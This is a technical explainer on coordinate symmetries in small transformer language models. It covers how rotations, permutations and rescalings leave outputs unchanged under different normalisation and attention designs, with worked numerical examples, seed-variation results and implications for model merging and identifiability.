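# Non-uniqueness and symmetry in embedding and rotation analyses of small language models

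## What embeddings are and why their coordinates can be arbitrary

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates with them to predict the next piece of text. Researchers study these vectors to find out what a model has learned about grammar, meaning or the world. But the vectors are not unique. Someone can change every number in them and adjust the rest of the model to match, and the model will behave exactly as before. Training the same model again from a different random start also gives different vectors, along with slightly different behaviour. A pattern in the vectors may therefore be an accident of one particular copy of the model. Distinguishing such accidents from real structure takes some geometry and, usually, a fair number of retrained models.

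### From tokens to logits

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model reads "so long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply other numbers. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a large body of text.

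Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and these embeddings together form the embedding matrix. A vector is a list of numbers, called its coordinates, and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. With two coordinates, the arrow lies on a flat page. Embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the geometry works the same way.

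The model looks up the embedding of each token in a text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. The transformer chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft describes the parts of each layer as reading from this stream and adding their output back into it. After the last layer, the model uses a second matrix, the unembedding, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It compares the final internal vector with each of these to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

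*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest possible case, a model with no layers. It looks up the embedding of the current token and passes it straight to the unembedding. Because the model has no access to earlier tokens, it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### A rotation worked by hand

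Suppose the model knows three tokens, "the", "cat" and "sat", and gives each a vector of two numbers. The current token is "the", whose embedding is (2, 1). The unembedding holds (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "sat" and (−1, 1) for "the". To get a logit, multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results, an operation called the dot product:

- "cat": 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- "sat": 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
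- "the": 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1

The softmax turns these into probabilities of 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 per cent, so the model expects "cat".

Turning all four arrows anticlockwise by 60 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (0.5x − 0.866y, 0.866x + 0.5y), because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 and the sine is about 0.866.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vector ("the") | (2, 1) | (0.134, 2.232) |
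| Unembedding of "cat" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.866) |
| Unembedding of "sat" | (0, 1) | (−0.866, 0.5) |
| Unembedding of "the" | (−1, 1) | (−1.366, −0.366) |
| Logit of "cat" | 2 | 2 |
| Logit of "sat" | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of "the" | −1 | −1 |

The rotation changed every coordinate but left every logit the same. For "cat", the new sum is 0.134 × 0.5 + 2.232 × 0.866 = 0.067 + 1.933 = 2, as before. A dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both vectors together doesn't change either.

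The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If h is the internal vector, U the unembedding and R the rotation, the new logits are (URᵀ)(Rh), where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The two rotations in the middle cancel and leave Uh, the old logits. R is an orthogonal matrix, meaning it keeps all lengths and angles the same. Reflections do that too, so this literature usually counts them as rotations. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the result for a general class of prediction models with embeddings. The paper advises interpreting a model's predictions and structural relationships rather than specific coordinate values.

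The adjustment to the unembedding is necessary because rotating only the internal vector changes the logits to 0.134 for "cat", 2.232 for "sat" and 2.098 for "the", so the model now predicts "sat".

You can also picture the harmless version by keeping the arrows fixed and turning the axes of the graph the opposite way. A set of axes is a basis, and coordinates always depend on the choice of basis. Changing the basis is like redrawing the grid on a map. Each town gets a new grid reference, but the distances between towns stay the same.

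### Two sources of non-uniqueness

The example shows an exact symmetry, which is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Many sets of weights therefore compute the same function, and some papers call the choice among them a gauge.

Real transformers have the same freedom, because their layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices. If we rotate everything the model writes into the stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, each layer receives exactly what it received before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed this out in 2021. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms it numerically, with errors of about 10⁻¹⁴, and shows that a rotation without the matching adjustment changes the function. The normalisation steps between layers limit which changes of coordinates are exact.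 In *ARO* (2026), Gong, Zazo and colleagues use the symmetry in training. Because rotated copies of a model all predict equally well, their method looks for coordinates in which the next update works better.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows how thoroughly such a change can mix the coordinates in an idealised class of networks that allows any reversible linear change of basis, including stretches and rotations. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. If no old coordinate is a weighted sum of the others, a new coordinate can match an old one only when its sum has a single nonzero weight. Most changes of basis contain no such sum, so two equivalent models may have no coordinates in common. In the 60-degree rotation, for example, both new coordinates mix both old ones.

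Variation between training runs is a separate issue. It arises because training starts from random weights and the text is presented in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two models trained independently with different seeds have different weights and compute slightly different functions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured that second difference. They took five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared the runs' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. Runs that differed only by an exact symmetry would have a divergence of zero, apart from rounding, but the trained models differed by more than that. Between roughly steps 256 and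 2,000 of training, the runs diverged sharply, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions diverged most for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs.

Average scores can hide differences between models trained with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

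Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model of about 200 million parameters, whose normalisation they had modified to work identically in every rotated basis. The model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, was about 3.02. The rotations changed it by tiny amounts, far less than changing the seed did.

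People confuse the two because both involve a rotation. Algebra alone shows that a single model can be rotated and the rotation compensated for. That a rotation carries one trained model's vectors close to another's is an empirical result, which may be only partly true and may not hold for the next pair of models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes independently trained transformers as computing the same function in rotated bases. For Pythia-70m, one of its test cases, "the same function" can only be an approximation, because Fehlauer and colleagues measured the difference between models of that size.

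Near-identical behaviour also does not mean that a symmetry connects two sets of weights. McCann also trained a tiny model on a bracket-matching task, where four retrained copies gave almost exactly the same outputs as the reference version. McCann then searched the known symmetries for one that aligned the weights. The largest average squared error stayed between 0.26 and 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set beforehand, though the search may have missed a better alignment. McCann's explanation is that a component can do the same job with several different weight settings, which no rotation of the residual stream would reconcile.

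### Why the models are small

Researchers need to train the same model several times, and sometimes in an unusual way, to tell which features of its embeddings are structural and which are accidental. Much of this work therefore uses models far smaller than commercial systems.

McCann's bracket-matching model has 104,448 parameters, two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. It is small enough that McCann could try to assign a role to every weight and could train the model ten times. Five of those runs shared the same input and output weights, and the other five shared nothing.

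The next step up is a model that writes English. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a dataset of simple children's stories on which models of roughly 1 million to 35 million parameters learn to write coherently after at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Caples and Neuhaus, in a post on the forum LessWrong, trained a 12-million-parameter model on these stories in under 15 minutes on newer hardware. To test whether Adam, the usual training algorithm, caused some odd features of the coordinates, they also trained the model with a simpler algorithm that needed about 16 times as many steps. The extra steps took only hours because the model was small, but would have been impractical for a large one.

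Researchers can use Pythia-70m, which has 71 million parameters and vectors of 512 numbers, without training it themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues extended the public Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, with 154 saved stages per run. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, is older and very widely studied. In 2021, Karamcheti and colleagues released a set of repeated GPT-2 training runs that includes this size.

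Small models are convenient to study, but their results may exaggerate how much the random seed matters in larger ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the smallest models were the ones whose runs with different seeds never reconverged. Exact symmetries carry over better to larger models because they depend on a model's design, not its size.

### Three claims and what they need

On its own, a statement such as "coordinate 17 encodes tense" describes only one stored file of weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) tests such statements by applying exact relabellings to models' coordinates. In one test, a method for finding influential coordinates identified ten in each of four models. After relabelling, the models' outputs were the same to within about 0.00002, but none of the ten index numbers matched until the researchers mapped the old labels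 to the new ones, after which all ten matched.

The claim becomes one about the model if it names a direction instead of a coordinate number, for example that pushing the internal vector in a certain direction raises the logits of past-tense verbs. This stays true under rotation because the direction rotates with everything else. To show that the axis itself matters, someone has to show that coordinate 17 tracks tense better than randomly chosen directions do. This can happen, since Caples and Neuhaus found that Adam makes some axes stand out, but an axis can stand out without meaning much. In the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a method for reading tokens off GPT-2's internal vectors seemed to succeed at 7 of 11 layers. But it had produced only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all of them generic filler, because of a few coordinates already known for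 their extreme values.

The cosine of two word vectors measures the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotations preserve the cosine, but stretching an axis generally changes it, even when a matching change to the next matrix keeps every prediction the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports substantial changes in cosine under such transformations, in experiments on a single layer of fairly small models. Anyone who claims that two words have cosine 0.8 therefore needs a reason to prefer the coordinates in which it was measured. They can adopt a stated convention, such as first rescaling the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions, or replace the cosine with a comparison that no linear change of coordinates affects.

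Evidence that two models learned the same features often comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train one on each model and check whether the directions match. McCann did this for pairs of Pythia-70m models and found that, at the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. But when McCann applied one model's autoencoder to another model's vectors, its reconstructions in the later layers were worse than always guessing the average vector. McCann attributes this to a large random rotation between the models. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the first result, because such a rotation ought to have ruined the match between directions too.

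Matching directions alone do not show that two models learned the same features. A researcher making that claim must also specify in advance which coordinate changes count as harmless, then show that features from one model respond to the same inputs in the other, and that the match is closer than it would be with a model that had learned something else.

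## Listing the changes of coordinates that leave a transformer's output the same

The changes of coordinates that leave a transformer's output the same depend on its design, including the type of normalisation and how it encodes word order. This is why GPT-2 and Llama have different lists of such changes. Most of either list follows from tracing a rotation through a single layer.

### Tracing a rotation through one layer

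Each layer, also called a block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by another matrix. Most current models normalise the residual vector before each part, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and then add the part's result back to the stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use one formula for both parts. With vectors written as columns, it is:

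h_new = h + W_out f(W_in N(h) + b_in) + b_out

Here h is the residual vector and N is the normalisation. W_in reads from the residual stream, W_out writes to it, and f is the nonlinear computation between them. The two b's are biases, which are learned constants.

To rotate the stream by R, change the weights as follows:

- Each token's embedding e becomes Re. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position, and these vectors need the same rotation.
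- Each reading matrix W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ, and its bias stays the same.
- Each writing matrix W_out becomes R W_out, and its bias b_out becomes R b_out.
- The unembedding U is a reading matrix, so it becomes U Rᵀ.

Suppose for now that normalising a rotated vector gives the rotated version of the normalised vector, so that N(Rh) = R N(h). The reading step then gives

W_in Rᵀ N(Rh) = W_in Rᵀ R N(h) = W_in N(h),

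which is what it gave before. The function f therefore receives the same numbers and returns the same result, and the writing matrix turns the old update into R times the old update. Adding this to the stream gives Rh + R(update) = R(h + update). The next layer starts from a rotated copy of what it used to receive, and the argument repeats until the unembedding cancels the last rotation. Attention patterns and neuron activations don't change at all, because they belong to f.

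The addition step also explains why the whole model must share one rotation. If the stream used rotation R₁ before a layer and R₂ after it, the addition would carry the old vector h forward as R₁h, but the next layer would need R₂h. The layer would have to add the difference, (R₂ − R₁)h, to its usual update. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a nonlinear layer can't produce this extra term, so only a global change of basis remains a symmetry. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) obtains a separate rotation for each layer, but only by adding a rotation matrix to the path that carries h past the layer, which changes the architecture. Fitting a different rotation at every layer when comparing two ordinary models therefore allows more freedom than the symmetry does.

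### Why plain RMSNorm allows any rotation

RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Without any learned multipliers, and with d coordinates, it is:

N(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The sum of squares is the squared length of h, and a rotation doesn't change length. The denominator is therefore the same for h and Rh, so N(Rh) = R N(h), as assumed above.

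For the vector (2, 1) and the 60-degree rotation from the earlier example, normalising and rotating give the same result in either order, ignoring ε. The vector's root mean square is √(5/2) = 1.581, so the normalised vector is (1.265, 0.632), and rotating it gives (0.085, 1.412). Rotating first gives (0.134, 2.232), whose root mean square is also 1.581, and dividing by that gives (0.085, 1.412) again.

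RMSNorm also removes the overall scale of its input, so *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adds one positive scale factor to the list. For example, multiplying everything written to the residual stream by 3 has no effect after normalisation. This is exact only if ε is zero or is multiplied by 9 to match, whereas rotations are exact for any ε.

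### Learned gains

In practice, RMSNorm multiplies each normalised coordinate by its own learned number, the normalisation gain. Suppose the gains in the example are 1 and 3. Normalising, applying the gains and then rotating gives (−1.011, 2.044). Rotating first, then normalising and applying the gains, gives (0.085, 4.235). The results differ, so the rotation no longer cancels.

There are two ways to deal with this. One is to fold the gains into the matrices that come next. If g is the list of gains and diag(g) is the matrix with those gains on its diagonal, then

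W_in (diag(g) N(h)) = (W_in diag(g)) N(h).

Multiplying each column of W_in by its gain and setting the gains to 1 leaves the model's function unchanged. The gains before attention go into the query, key and value matrices, and the gains of the final normalisation go into the unembedding. After that, any rotation of the coordinates leaves the output the same. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, folds the gains in this way before rotating. A normalisation layer with a single gain for all coordinates needs no folding, since it already commutes with every rotation, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves.

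Folding requires the normalisation to be on the branch leading into attention or the MLP. In the original transformer and in BERT, it is on the residual stream, so its gains also multiply the vector that bypasses the next attention or MLP layer, and a reading matrix can't absorb that scaling.

If the gains instead stay where they are, the rotated model needs new gains g′ with diag(g′) R = R diag(g), so R diag(g) Rᵀ must be diagonal. If all the gains differ, R must then be a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip the signs of some of them. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs.

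The choice between these lists depends on the claim. The model computes the same function before and after folding, so an analysis of what the outputs determine should allow every rotation that folding makes possible. The signed permutations apply when the model has to stay in its stored form, for example to edit individual coordinates or reuse the optimizer's records. The gains alone don't make the axes meaningful, although Adam can still make some of them stand out.

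### LayerNorm and the average coordinate

LayerNorm first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats this direction differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Even without gains, a rotation that leaves the output the same must keep the all-ones direction in place or reverse it. This leaves the rotations of the other d − 1 dimensions, the group that *Transformer models are gauge invariant* describes.

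Keeping distinct gains reduces the list further, to permutations, with or without flipping every sign. Flipping signs independently fails because it changes the average. The vector (4, 1, 1) has average 2 and becomes (2, −1, −1) after LayerNorm subtracts it. If we flip the last entry's sign before the subtraction, (4, 1, −1) has average 1.33 and becomes (2.67, −0.33, −2.33), whereas a symmetry would require (2, −1, 1). Flipping every sign works because the average flips too, but the learned offset that LayerNorm adds at the end must also change sign.

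Ashkboos and colleagues recover the full set of rotations by rewriting a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model. They subtract the average from every embedding and from the output of every writing matrix. The stream then always has average zero, so the subtraction in LayerNorm is no longer needed. The gains go into the reading matrices as before. LayerNorm's offset goes into the biases that follow, which can mean adding a constant to each token's logit at the end. They used this freedom to rotate each model's vectors onto their directions of greatest variation and delete the least important coordinates. Removing up to 25 per cent of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99 per cent of its performance on standard tasks, and the loss came from the deletion because the rotation is exact.

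### Sweeney's theorem and its numerical check

In June 2026, John Sweeney proved the general result for models that keep their gains, in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. The theorem covers orthogonal changes of the residual stream that follow the reading and writing rules above:

- For LayerNorm, permutations are allowed, with or without one sign flip applied to all coordinates.
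- For RMSNorm, permutations with independent sign flips are allowed.
- For RMSNorm, no larger set of orthogonal changes works, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation layer.

Linear maps allow any rotation because the reading and writing rules cancel it, but normalisation excludes most rotations. The proof extends this result from one layer to the next by induction. All the normalisation layers share one stream, so two coordinates with equal gains in one layer can't mix if their gains differ in another. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public RMSNorm models and found ties within single layers, involving as many as 345 coordinates, but no pair of coordinates tied in every layer.

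The theorem doesn't classify every pair of weight settings that compute the same function, and it doesn't cover stretches or changes inside a layer.

For the numerical check, Sweeney applied random allowed relabellings to seven models, from the 60-million-parameter T5-small to Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the largest change in any output score on a few short prompts or images. No score in any model changed by more than 0.000128, which is consistent with rounding error. Flipping GPT-2's coordinate signs independently, which is not allowed for LayerNorm under the theorem, changed a logit by 105.8, more than 800,000 times as much. This shows that the test can detect a forbidden change.

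In another control, Sweeney reproduced a likely programming mistake by adding biases to two writing steps in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and relabelling everything except those biases. Logits moved by up to 10.1. The same comparison is worth running first on any code that rotates a model, since a forgotten bias or position vector would otherwise look like a scientific result.

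Sweeney ran these checks in 32-bit arithmetic. Coarse rounding breaks the symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) took two equally fine-tuned copies of the 500-million-parameter Qwen-2.5 and gave one of them extra rotations that cancel each other out. At 16-bit precision, both copies had a perplexity of 9.56 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the rotated copy scored 16.76 and the other 27.69. These scores come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, but the gap is large. An analyst should therefore test symmetries before compressing a model.

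### Rotations inside attention heads

Some changes of coordinates within attention leave the residual stream unchanged. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. From each position's normalised vector x, a head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x, which often have 64 coordinates each. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream.

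Queries and keys meet only in that dot product, so rotating both leaves every score the same. In fact any invertible matrix A will do if the keys receive the inverse of its transpose, written A⁻ᵀ:

(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way. Replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B, leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. The head's output also stays the same because averaging over positions is linear. Each head can have its own A and B, and any biases on queries, keys and values must change too. Reordering the heads doesn't change the result either, since the model adds up their outputs.

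Several papers consider only the rotations among these matrices. One reason is that weight decay, the common training penalty on large weights, doesn't change under rotations but can change under stretches, as Bento and Seabra show. A 64-dimensional rotation has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 independent angles, one for each pair of axes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with two pairings each, query with key and value with output, which makes 580,608 angles in all. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, put this total at about 0.5 per cent of the parameter count. They removed the freedom to rotate by adding biases to the queries and values. A rotation would have to turn these biases too, but training doesn't adjust them.

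Rotary position encoding, which Llama and many other recent models use, removes most of the query–key freedom. It divides a head's 64 coordinates into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a plane. At position t, it rotates the query and key in plane j by an angle tθ_j, with a different speed θ_j for each plane. The score between a query q at position t and a key k at position s is then qᵀ P(s − t) k, where P(s − t) rotates each plane j by (s − t)θ_j.

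*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes survive. If A acts on the queries and B on the keys, the scores stay the same only when

Aᵀ P(τ) B = P(τ) for every distance τ.

At distance zero, P is the identity, so B must be A⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting this back shows that B must commute with P(τ) at every distance. When all the planes rotate at different speeds, only matrices that act on each plane separately commute with P(τ). Within each plane, the change of coordinates can rotate the query and key by the same angle, and can stretch the query if it shrinks the key by the same factor. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes the same group as one nonzero complex number per plane.

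The number of free query–key angles therefore falls from 2,016 to 32. If some planes turn at the same speed, they can mix, which leaves more freedom. The same is true of models that apply rotary encoding to only some of a head's coordinates, because the remaining coordinates all have speed zero and can mix with each other. Values and outputs keep their full freedom in every case, because rotary encoding doesn't act on them.

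Some models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The heads in a group must then also share their changes of coordinates.

### Neurons, logits and tied embeddings

MLP neurons can be reordered but not rotated. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. This isn't true of rotation. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which becomes (0, 1) when rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

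A neuron's number is therefore arbitrary, but a neuron is not an arbitrary mixture of other neurons, as a residual coordinate can be of other coordinates. Rotating the residual stream leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. Anyone making a claim about "neuron 300 in layer 4" has to account only for reordering and, in some designs, rescaling. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the model's output unchanged. The smoother functions GELU and SiLU don't generally allow this in a plain MLP.

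Llama and similar models use gated MLPs, which compute two numbers per neuron, apply the nonlinear function to the first and multiply the result by the second. Scaling the second number by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, doesn't change the model's output if we divide the neuron's output weights by the same factor, so even the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, also includes a shift of all logits among the symmetries. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax. The probabilities stay the same but the raw logits don't, so an analyst has to decide which counts as the output.

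Many small models tie their embeddings, using one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Rotations and signed permutations still leave the output of these models the same, because they transform a token's vector in the same way in both roles. The logit shift generally changes the output, because adding a vector to every unembedding also changes every input.

After folding the final normalization gains into the unembedding matrix, it no longer equals the embedding matrix, so the model has to store the two separately. Each token then has two different vectors, and an analyst who measures angles between "the embeddings" needs to specify which ones.

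### What the symmetries do to averaged models

Ignoring these symmetries can harm model fusion, which averages the weights of two trained models to make one. Sweeney averaged TinyLlama with a relabelled copy of itself. The two models computed the same function, but on the straight line between their weights the loss peaked at 6.36 above its normal value. Undoing the relabelling before averaging removed the peak entirely.

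Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, applied the idea to models whose relationship was unknown. Before averaging two models, they used an exact formula to rotate each attention head of one so that its weights were as close as possible to the other's. They tested this on fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For DeBERTa, rotating before simple averaging raised the score on recognising names in text from 27.5 to 31.3, and from 10.8 to 23.3 on text from a different source. RoBERTa's scores under simple averaging barely changed, perhaps because its copies started from the same weights and had little rotation to undo. For two image models, rotating first raised the accuracy of simple averaging from 7.6 to 10.2 per cent, but guessing would score about 10 per cent because the test had ten classes. Rotating the heads takes little computation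 and rarely lowers the score, but it doesn't always produce a usable average.

Li and Shen used a longer list of symmetries, including residual rotations and neuron permutations, and adjusted the continuous ones in both models to reduce the loss along the line between them. For language models with 160 million parameters, the peak in loss along this line almost disappeared. Since symmetries can't change what either model computes, much of the original peak must have come from mismatched coordinates. The result shows that the models along the line also predict well, but not that the two original models compute the same function.

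### Writing the list for a particular model

In a model with vectors of 512 numbers, the width of Pythia-70m, a rotation of the residual stream has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 independent angles. If the model keeps distinct RMSNorm gains, none of these angles can vary without changing the output. Signed permutations still leave the output the same, and the number of them has 1,321 digits. If the model uses LayerNorm and its gains are folded into the weights, 130,305 angles can vary, and folding in the mean subtraction too frees the other 511.

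Suppose the model also has six layers, each with eight 64-dimensional heads. Its 96 query–key and value–output pairings add 193,536 angles if every pairing can rotate freely. Full rotary encoding reduces this number to 98,304, and nearly all of the remaining angles are in the value–output pairings.

Before measuring anything, the analyst should choose the row in the table below that matches each part of the model and record whether the gains are folded. For example, GPT-2 as stored has LayerNorm with gains, no rotary encoding, a plain GELU MLP and tied embeddings. TinyLlama has RMSNorm with gains, rotary encoding and a gated MLP. The counts in the table assume a width of 512, 64-dimensional heads and normalisation on the branches. They leave out the overall scale factor and the rescaling of gains against the next matrix.

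| Part of the model | Design | Allowed changes | Continuous freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | RMSNorm, gains folded or all equal | Any rotation | 130,816 angles |
| Residual stream | RMSNorm, distinct gains kept | Permutations with independent sign flips | None |
| Residual stream | LayerNorm, gains and mean subtraction folded | Any rotation | 130,816 angles |
| Residual stream | LayerNorm, only gains folded | Rotations that keep or reverse the all-ones direction | 130,305 angles |
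| Residual stream | LayerNorm, distinct gains kept | Permutations with at most one global sign flip | None |
| Query with key | No rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix, undone in the keys | 4,096 numbers per head; 2,016 angles if only rotations count |
| Query with key | Rotary encoding on all coordinates, distinct speeds | A separate turn and stretch in each plane | 32 angles and 32 scales per head |
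| Value with output | Any of the designs above | Any invertible matrix, undone in the output | 4,096 numbers per head; 2,016 angles if only rotations count |
| MLP neurons | Plain, GELU or SiLU | Permutations | None |
| MLP neurons | Plain, ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling | One scale per neuron |
| MLP neurons | Gated | Permutations and any nonzero rescaling of the ungated number | One scale per neuron |
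| Unembedding | Separate from the embedding | The stream's rotation, plus one vector added to every token if only probabilities count | 512 numbers |
| Unembedding | Tied to the embedding | The stream's rotation, applied to both roles | None beyond the stream's |

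## Choosing quantities that the model's outputs determine

The examples so far changed a model's weights and checked that its outputs stayed the same. An analyst also needs to know how much two models' vectors can differ when both models give every token the same probability after every text. At the last layer, the vectors can differ by any invertible linear map, which can stretch them as well as rotate them. Such a map can change cosine similarities, but it leaves several other quantities unchanged.

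### Solving for the final vector

Let f(x) be the final vector after a text x, meaning the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding, with the last normalisation and its gains already applied. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y, so that y's logit is f(x) · g(y). Taking the ratio of two tokens' probabilities cancels the softmax's denominator and leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

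The left side depends only on the outputs, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for f(x).

In the earlier three-token model, the log ratio of "cat" to "the" is 3, and that of "sat" to "the" is 2. The corresponding differences between unembedding vectors are (1, 0) − (−1, 1) = (2, −1) and (0, 1) − (−1, 1) = (1, 0). If the final vector is (u, v), then 2u − v = 3 and u = 2, which gives the example's original vector, (2, 1).

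Someone who sees only the probabilities doesn't know the unembedding, and a different unembedding would lead to a different final vector. But the two solutions have a simple relationship. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates. Choose d pairs of tokens and put the differences between their unembedding vectors into the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Because the log ratios are equal,

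L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x) = A f(x).

The matrix A contains no x, so the same linear map connects the two models' final vectors after every text. This is the proof that Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, gave for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. A similar argument covers the unembedding. In full, two models with equal probabilities satisfy

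f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c is one vector shared by all tokens. The final vectors are therefore identifiable up to an invertible linear map.

The theorem has a diversity condition because its proof needs L and L′ to be invertible. The differences between unembedding vectors must span all d dimensions, and so must the final vectors. This takes at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 coordinates, so it has enough tokens. Roeder and colleagues add that random starting weights satisfy the condition with probability 1.

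For vectors of 512 numbers, A has 262,144 free entries, about twice the 130,816 angles needed to specify a rotation. The extra freedom comes from stretching and shearing.

### Directions that never reach the output

Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee diversity. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with three tokens and two coordinates, in which the unembedding vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first from the other two gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span one dimension instead of two.

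All three tokens have a first coordinate of 1, so the final vector's first coordinate adds the same amount to every logit. The final vector (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 3 and 1, and (7, 1) gives 7, 8 and 6. The softmax turns both sets into probabilities of 24.5, 66.5 and 9.0 per cent. The first coordinate could therefore have any value, and a different one after each text, without changing any prediction. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to it, which bends a straight row of final vectors into a ripple that no linear map could produce.

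The outputs still determine the second coordinate, up to a scale factor. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that, after removing the directions that can't affect the probabilities, the remaining parts of two equivalent models agree up to an invertible linear map, even if the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. They call the number of remaining dimensions the effective complexity. It is the same for all models with the same probabilities, and it is 1 in the example.

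GPT-2 has a mild form of this problem once an analyst folds its last LayerNorm into the unembedding. The coordinates of each final normalized vector then add up to zero, so adding a multiple of the all-ones vector to any token's unembedding vector doesn't change that token's logit. The component along the all-ones direction still affects the unembedding vector's length and its cosine with other vectors, so it is best to remove it before measuring either.

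The theorem also shows which linear findings carry over between equivalent models. A linear probe classifies a vector using a weighted sum of its coordinates. If a probe with weights w detects from f(x) whether a text is in English, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same answers from A f(x). Marconato and colleagues prove this for probes that reproduce the model's own answers to a follow-up question, such as "Is the text written in English?" Provided that such a probe relies only on directions that affect the output, either all models with the same probabilities have one or none do.

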